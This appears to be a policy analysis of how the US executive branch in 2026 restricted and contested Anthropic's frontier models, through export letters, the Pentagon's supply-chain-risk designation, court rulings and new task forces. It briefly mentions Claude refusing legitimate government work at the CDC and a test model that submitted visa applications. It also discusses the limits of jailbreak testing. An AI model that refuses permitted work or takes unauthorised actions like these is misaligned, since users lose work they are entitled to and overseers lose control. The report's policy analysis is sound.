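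Commerce could respond that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing the software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model a controlled release. The analogy is good but imperfect, since a company that distils a model may gain most of what it wanted without reconstructing the original.

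The specific provisions Lutnick cited were also an odd fit. One concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered Canadians and Britons too. Another permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A rule written under President Biden would have put model weights on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

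Loveless presents the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a sensible account of the law's purpose but a less convincing reading of its text. Congress seems to have had doubts too. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible, but he wrote that on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain".

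### Congress and the courts respond

On 18 June, four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets for emerging technologies, and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence use. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested answers by 26 June. Members cannot compel a reply with such a letter, and by that date Lutnick was already easing the restriction.

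Anthropic negotiated over the directive, though it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, challenged the directive in court. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and its software developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to set the directive aside and calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, was also worried about the precedent, and asks in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

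Lutnick lifted the restriction a week after Legion sued, and no ruling appears to have followed. Courts usually dismiss a case once the plaintiff has nothing left to win. Legion could argue that the government might repeat the action, but it would have to persuade a judge that Legion itself faced a real risk of this. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to sue agencies. A challenger would have to rely on harder arguments, such as that Commerce went beyond its statute or violated the Constitution.

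The suspension ended when the company reached an agreement with the Commerce Department, which had imposed it, before Congress or a judge could do much about it. The courts therefore have not settled whether prompting a model is an export, and Commerce can treat it as one again.

### Requests that companies find hard to refuse

While Fable was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI presented the restricted launch as a limited preview for trusted partners. It said it had "shared" their participation "with the government", a weaker claim than Axios's report of government approval. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider availability while it helped officials develop a repeatable process. The framework under the June order was not due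 until 1 August, so OpenAI was following an unfinished procedure.

The administration's next step was Gold Eagle, a programme for sharing information about software vulnerabilities. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, announced it on 14 July. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *백악관, 사이버 보안 민관협력 허브 '골드이글' 출범*, the government is developing the platform with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and AI companies can voluntarily submit models for evaluation before release.

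Two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was taking a larger role in deciding who may use the newest models. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele* quotes one source as saying that Gold Eagle would make the White House the hub that decides which organisations may test or use them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, might then need government approval for the partners they admit, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. A White House official told CNBC that participation was voluntary and that companies still decided the timing and extent of their releases.

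The official's description and the source's could both be accurate. The June order provides for developers and the government to choose trusted partners together, so a company could enter the arrangement voluntarily and officials could then object to one of its partners. The published order does not settle the main question, which is whether a company can overrule such an objection without repercussions.

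The administration has kept secret the documents that might settle this question. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a watchdog group, sued to obtain the text, the list of trusted partners and information on the programme's legal authority. On 30 October, the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes confusion among companies hoping to become trusted partners.

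The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is public, but a company that misses one of the accord's milestones for auditors and board review breaks no law, only a promise to the president. How much the accord constrains the companies depends on whether they expect the administration to punish them in other ways, such as through contracts or another export letter.

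### How the tools compare

| Tool | Decision point | Legal basis | Speed | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence letter | Access | Export Control Reform Act, on a disputed reading | Hours | Commerce or the president; a court; Congress by law |
| Executive Order 14409 | Release and early access | The president's authority over officials; no duty on developers | 60 days to design the framework | Any president, by a new order; a developer can decline |
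| Request over GPT-5.6 | Release | OpenAI cited none | Immediate, with a general launch in July | The White House, or OpenAI by going ahead |
| Gold Eagle | Access, if CNBC's source is right | Executive Order 14409, for the clearinghouse | About a month | Any president; a company can leave |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, which could extend to training | None; a voluntary agreement | Months | Any signatory, for itself |

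Only the export letter bound a company, and it worked within hours because Anthropic runs its models as a service that it can switch off. The same letter would have had little effect on a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The letter's success fits the prediction that presidents are most effective on licences, exports and anything they can call national security.

None of these tools lets a president tell a company what to train. The export letter came closest, by cutting Anthropic's foreign researchers off from the company's best models for two weeks. A longer ban could slow a laboratory considerably, because American AI companies depend on foreign talent. To make a company produce something, a president would need a different law, perhaps the Defense Production Act, which covers industrial mobilisation.

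A president can undo a previous president's orders. Biden signed his main AI order in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service finds that several tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the one he had revoked. Federal policy moved away from government testing of AI models, then partly back, without Congress passing a law.

### Writing the power into law

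Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power over Fable, but accepted that the government should have such a power. It wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe models that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the suspension, Amodei had proposed that officials act on third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the procedure.

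Congress could create an AI security review agency by statute and specify which models it reviews, what evidence justifies a block, how long a block lasts and where a company can appeal. The main advantage would be that one agency had both the technical expertise to judge models and the legal authority to restrict them. In June 2026, both CAISI and the export bureau belonged to the Commerce Department, yet Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited no technical finding from CAISI or anyone else. An agency that had to publish its reasons could not easily have ignored its own testers, and would have had to explain why it restricted Fable but not GPT-5.5.

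Speed is the main difficulty. A jailbreak can spread online in an afternoon, so an agency that must hold a hearing before acting would be too late. Congress could allow an emergency block that expires after, say, ten days unless the agency publishes evidence for extending it, which resembles the temporary power the Center for American Progress favours. The agency would also need enough experts to use those ten days well. Without them, it would probably either approve whatever the companies sent it or extend every block to be safe.

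A more basic objection is that a new statute would strengthen the power it was meant to limit. Commerce had to stretch an export law to cover Fable, which gives a future target some chance in court. Under the new statute, a president who controlled the agency's leaders would have a much firmer legal basis for withholding a model. The risk would therefore depend largely on whether the president could dismiss them.

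## Can an AI company refuse the US military?

An American AI company can refuse the terms the military wants, and so far no court has forced one to accept them. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. It has kept both limits. In response, the Pentagon has excluded the company from defence work, and in September a federal appeals court upheld that exclusion.

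### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), whose account both sides mostly accept. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the military was looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but already contained the two limits. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the policy technically.

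In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. For example, an agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the war secretary, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to compromise.

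That month, an Anthropic executive also questioned a software contractor about Claude's part in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use, but Michael later cited the episode as evidence of hostility.

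Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

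The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from selling Anthropic computing power.

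The paperwork came later, with a four-page risk memo from Michael on 2 March and formal findings that Hegseth signed under two different laws on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. They didn't reach one, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to sue in two courts because a challenge under one of the laws goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

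### Two supply chain laws

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that attackers could plant malicious components in military systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The two laws define a supply chain risk similarly, but National Law Review identifies the differences in wording that decided the two cases.

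| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who can use the law | The Pentagon | Executive agencies generally |
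| Required finding | No less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws would cover a supplier that secretly inserts code to make a radar fail. A supplier that openly sells a radar with one function disabled is hardly an adversary, but it has arguably manipulated the product. Anthropic's position was close to the second supplier's.

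### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the ban in March. In August, Judge Rita Lin made the block permanent. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing, and misapplied § 3252.

On the speech claim, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public criticism had helped cause the punishment, and then whether the government would have done the same without it. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin disagreed, because the two limits had been in place for about two years while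 officials praised Claude and granted Anthropic security clearances.

She also relied on a statement by government lawyers that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company. That inference is questionable because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered Anthropic that way out.

The government also argued that it had acted as a customer, which would give it more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech. Lin answered that a customer can end a contract but cannot forbid other companies from dealing with the supplier. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

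An American company is normally entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government labels it a security risk. A hearing could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government then dropped the claim about live interference and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a later version.

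Lin read § 3252 as applying to covert sabotage rather than to contract terms that a supplier states openly. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that nothing less intrusive would work but never explained why. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon relied on one by Michael, who was still negotiating with the company.

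But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no authority to tell agencies to stop using Claude, finding that the company had not proved it. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

At the oral argument in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports. The other two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, outvoted her in September.

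The court asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. He accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him.

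The majority also needed evidence that this could endanger the military. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and the disagreement over the overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

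Both incidents look like weaker evidence in Lin's account. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the public version of Claude rather than the one made for national security, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In the other incident, Anthropic did not try to stop the operation. Still, the refusals show that safety training can obstruct legitimate government work. At the hearing, Rao called such a model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Officials can test Claude but cannot confirm by inspecting it that it will always obey. However, the government had conceded to Lin that the same is true of models from Anthropic's competitors.

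According to National Law Review, the majority also found that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude, and that the need to act quickly justified letting Anthropic respond afterwards. On Anthropic's speech argument, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon had done business with the company through years of its public advocacy, and excluded it only when it refused a contract term.

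Henderson's dissent concerned the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. She therefore read it as covering hostile or deceptive acts of a similar kind. A library rule against "stealing, forging or otherwise altering" records would not normally apply to a librarian who corrects a spelling mistake. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. According to National Law Review, a software supplier could now qualify for designation merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, even though the older law already used the word "adversary".

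The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, but the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin attributed its actions to Anthropic's speech, while Katsas attributed them to the contract dispute. They may have disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. A contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own supply chain, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it.

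On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers almost every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

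### Veto or refusal to sell?

The government's case rests on who commands the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Michael told the court that Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He argued that a captain whose ship was under drone attack could not wait for an unelected person in San Francisco to answer the phone.

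The government also has an argument for doing more than ending its own contract. Defence contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, so the military could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on its model. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and noted that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo. The concern is reasonable, but it supports excluding Claude only from military work, not from a contractor's unrelated business.

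Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions. It argues that a supplier who declines to sell for one purpose has no veto if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, a buyer may switch suppliers but may not use a security label to frighten off the supplier's other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and the company estimated that those actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Companies that fear such punishment may also be slower to warn the government about what their models cannot do safely.

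The two positions are compatible as long as there is competition. The Pentagon can insist on full control over the systems it buys, and Anthropic can decline to sell on those terms. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, which weakens his claim that Anthropic held a veto. That claim would be much stronger if one company had a model that the military needed and nobody else could match.

### What other companies accepted

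Google had refused military work eight years earlier, with much milder consequences. In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Thousands of its employees signed a protest letter. In June 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon gave the work to other contractors, including Palantir, but did not blacklist Google, which won a share of a large military cloud contract in 2022. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

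Google's withdrawal was easier for the Pentagon to accept in one respect, because Google left the project, while Anthropic wanted to stay and keep its conditions. Anthropic had also been the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, which made them harder to replace.

By 2026, Anthropic's competitors were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose in classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI says its contract permits all lawful purposes but contains limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits refer largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, so the government may be able to loosen them by changing the policy. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff,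 but he was not a neutral judge because he runs a competing company.

OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud and keep control of its safety software. If so, it may be better able to interfere with its models during an operation than Anthropic was with a copy of Claude it could not reach. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement, which suggests it objected more to Anthropic claiming the right to set limits than to any technical means of enforcing them.

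### What the courts restrained

Lin's injunction stopped most of what Trump and Hegseth had announced. It bars the agencies she named from carrying out the government-wide ban, and contractors can use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. The government appealed the temporary version but obeyed it for five months. Besides the court orders, agencies may have returned to Anthropic because its new Mythos model was useful, which gave officials their own motive to relax the ban. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos in April.

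The courts did much less to restrain the Pentagon itself. The exclusion applied throughout the case because the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the FASCSA finding during a military conflict. In March, the Pentagon had given its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and that deadline passed at the start of September, more than three weeks before the court ruled. Even if Katsas had agreed with Anthropic, the company would have had to win back business it had already lost. This fits the prediction that courts narrow executive action more often than they overturn it, and defer most during a conflict.

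The rulings limited how the Pentagon could treat a supplier, but neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Other executive agencies could also use FASCSA to exclude Anthropic, and on the majority's reading, none of them would need to show that Anthropic meant any harm. Anthropic could still cite Lin's finding of retaliation in court, but an agency's ban can take effect long before judges decide whether it is lawful, as the Pentagon's did.

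## Who decides inside the US executive branch?

No single office in the US executive branch is in charge of frontier AI. The president can overrule any department but settles few disputes himself, and the departments want different things. The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American technology exports. The Pentagon wants AI without conditions set by the supplier. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones, wants whichever model is best for that work, and in 2026 it wanted one from the company that the Pentagon had just banned.

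### Which body holds which power

| Body | Main power over frontier AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Licenses exports of chips and, on a disputed reading of the law, access to models | Needs a link to exports or foreign persons |
| CAISI, the testing office inside Commerce (since renamed) | Tests models that companies submit | Cannot demand a model or block its release |
| Pentagon | Chooses suppliers, sets contract terms and excludes companies as supply chain risks | Cannot make rules for civilian customers |
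| NSA, part of the Pentagon | Uses models in cyber operations; its director decides which ones the June order covers | Developers take part voluntarily |
| Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence budget; the current director also leads Trump's AI task force | No power to regulate companies |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigates and sues companies over unfair or deceptive practices | Cannot license models before release |
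| Justice Department | Prosecutes crimes and defends the government in court | Needs a law that somebody has broken |
| White House staff | Coordinate agencies and ask companies to delay or restrict models | Their requests bind nobody legally |

Commerce formally has the strongest position because it oversees both export licences and the testers, but decisions have often depended on who reached the president. In April 2025, the administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of its last permitted AI chips in China. Trump reversed that decision in July in return for a share of the revenue, after Nvidia's Jensen Huang met him in the Oval Office. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), republished from an August 2026 New York Times article, recounts the episode and attributes much of the administration's AI policy to "whim and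 influence".

When officials disagree for long enough, companies decide by default. The administration revoked a Biden rule that limited which countries could freely buy the most powerful chips, and officials then clashed over its replacement. Some American companies concluded that, in the meantime, they could sell advanced chips to certain Chinese firms operating outside China.

### The Pentagon's ban and the NSA's exception

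On 6 March 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even from systems for nuclear weapons and cyber warfare. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only Davies could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and the unit had to send her a plan for reducing the risk.

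The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so the ban applied to it. Six weeks later, Axios reported that the NSA was using an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Katz (2026), in *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning*, relays the report and adds that officials were divided and that some wanted to end the dispute so they could use Anthropic's tools. Two days before the Axios report, while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, its CEO, Dario Amodei, discussed the government's use of Mythos with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

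NSA officials argued that without Mythos, it would be much harder to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. They were also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government told the Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". By August, the Pentagon had barred Claude from intelligence analysis and code writing but let the NSA use versions of Mythos on what officials called an "experimental" basis.

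The Pentagon had a reasonable case for holding firm. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the military had erred by relying too heavily on one AI producer, even if it seemed ahead of its competitors. Making exceptions for the best model could lead to the same reliance again. Most of the department did switch. By August, officials said other models had replaced Claude in nearly all the classified systems that had used it. The department had also removed Anthropic's tools from Maven, which suggests targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) reported in September that the remaining classified systems would soon switch too. A spokesperson later announced that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic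 AI*, but did not mention the NSA.

If Davies granted the NSA an exemption, its use of Mythos complied with the ban she wrote. Either way, Pete Hegseth had formal authority over the NSA, while the agency's specialists knew the drawbacks of obeying him. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that an informed subordinate will often prevail in such a case. But the specialists' influence had limits. In June, during the suspension of Anthropic's newest models, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

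Military contractors had less certainty than the NSA. In mid-July, the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic products from all software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk their Pentagon business. Within a month, it told them to "stand by" and said that, for the time being, they did not have to remove anything that connected to Air Force systems. It warned that it could change this guidance again depending on the litigation. A Pentagon official said that the new guidance was temporary and that the order to remove Anthropic was absolute.

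A contractor that started work in July may therefore have spent money replacing software it could have kept, while one that waited was better off, at least for a while. If contractors learn from this, they will be slower to obey the next instruction, which would make even a sensible ban harder to enforce.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Michael, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of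 the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which handles licensing and testing.

According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's members include Vice President Vance and Hegseth, and David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Bessent.

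The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to report to Trump on AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter directs it to propose ways to strengthen the government's response, but only "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The task force is also reportedly meant to consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards. It can recommend such a requirement, but Congress would probably have to create it.

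At that meeting, the leaders divided the work. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael leads a committee on incident reporting, Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, oversee the White House accord. Sacks leads a study of the risks, for which the president's science advisers will examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

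The leaders did warn AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes their first case, in which a test model at Anthropic had submitted visa applications.

Michael is an awkward choice to design the reporting system. He wrote the memo that labelled Anthropic a security risk, partly because of what the company had said to the press. When a Times reporter asked him in May whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favour, he answered, "not at the Department of War". A company that reports a dangerous flaw to him has to trust that he won't use the report against it. Companies that doubt this may report only what they expect to become public anyway, unless Congress makes reporting compulsory or protects companies that report.

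Clayton might also let the industry set up its own regulator, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have one, FINRA, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and can overturn its rules. An AI equivalent would have no comparable supervisor unless Congress provided one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has complained more broadly that the task force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress's authority.

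### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

Trump may have chosen Clayton more for his career than for his office. Clayton chaired the SEC in Trump's first term and later the board of the investment firm Apollo, according to his biography from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. He expects AI rules to develop through dialogue and has cited how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk.

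Clayton's present job has some advantages for AI policy. Congress created it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew. The statute (GovInfo) makes the director responsible for getting intelligence to the president, department heads, military commanders and Congress. Clayton can therefore bring together what separate agencies know about Chinese models or AI-assisted hacking, which no official at Commerce could easily do.

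But the director commands few of the people who would carry out an AI policy. The NSA answers to the Pentagon, and the export officials answer to Howard Lutnick. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative plan for a new administration, called the director's powers ambiguous and dependent on support from the White House. As recently as June, people close to Trump expected him to all but eliminate the office, according to the Washington Examiner's *Inside Trump's plan to tear down ODNI* (2026). Four months later, he put its director in charge of AI. Clayton's influence over AI companies comes from Trump, who can withdraw it at any time.

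Clayton also has two tasks that could conflict. As intelligence chief, he should tell the president how dangerous the technology is, even if the answer is unwelcome. As head of the task force, he promotes a policy of staying ahead of China with little regulation. Senators had already worried about political pressure on the office under Bill Pulte, the acting director before Clayton. Lawfare quotes Senator Mark Warner's view that the White House expected Pulte to "provide the narrative it wants, not the intelligence we need". The same pressure could affect a report on AI risk, though Warner was not talking about Clayton. Much of the evidence for such a report would be secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether political pressure had shaped it.

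### The FTC inquiry

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. If a company told customers that it had secured its models, and its internal records showed otherwise, the FTC could sue it for deception. The FTC would have a harder case against a company that had described a dangerous model honestly.

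Congress designed the FTC as a commission with some independence from the president. Yet its chairman is now also vice chair of a White House task force, and Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies. This arrangement could make the voluntary accord more effective, since a company might keep its promises to avoid a lawsuit. It could also let the administration be lenient with companies it likes, and outsiders can't easily assess an investigation that never leads to a case.

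The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its leaders, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, report to Todd Blanche, the attorney general, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Their job includes preventing prosecutors from pursuing overlapping cases. Under the founding memo, prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That would make policy more consistent, and it would also give Blanche's deputies early warning of any case against a company the administration favours.

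### Can the government check what companies tell it?

In 2024, before models like Mythos existed, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI, a twentieth of the maximum value of Anthropic's two-year Pentagon contract. Companies supply some of the engineers and computing power that the government lacks, as Anthropic promised to do after the June suspension. This makes better tests possible, but it also means that companies help test their own models.

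Testers who have a model can fairly easily measure how well it finds software flaws, or try a known jailbreak against its safeguards, but they cannot prove that no other jailbreak exists. They also cannot tell from the finished model alone whether a company ignored warnings during training. That would require access to the company's records or employees, which CAISI depends on companies to grant voluntarily.

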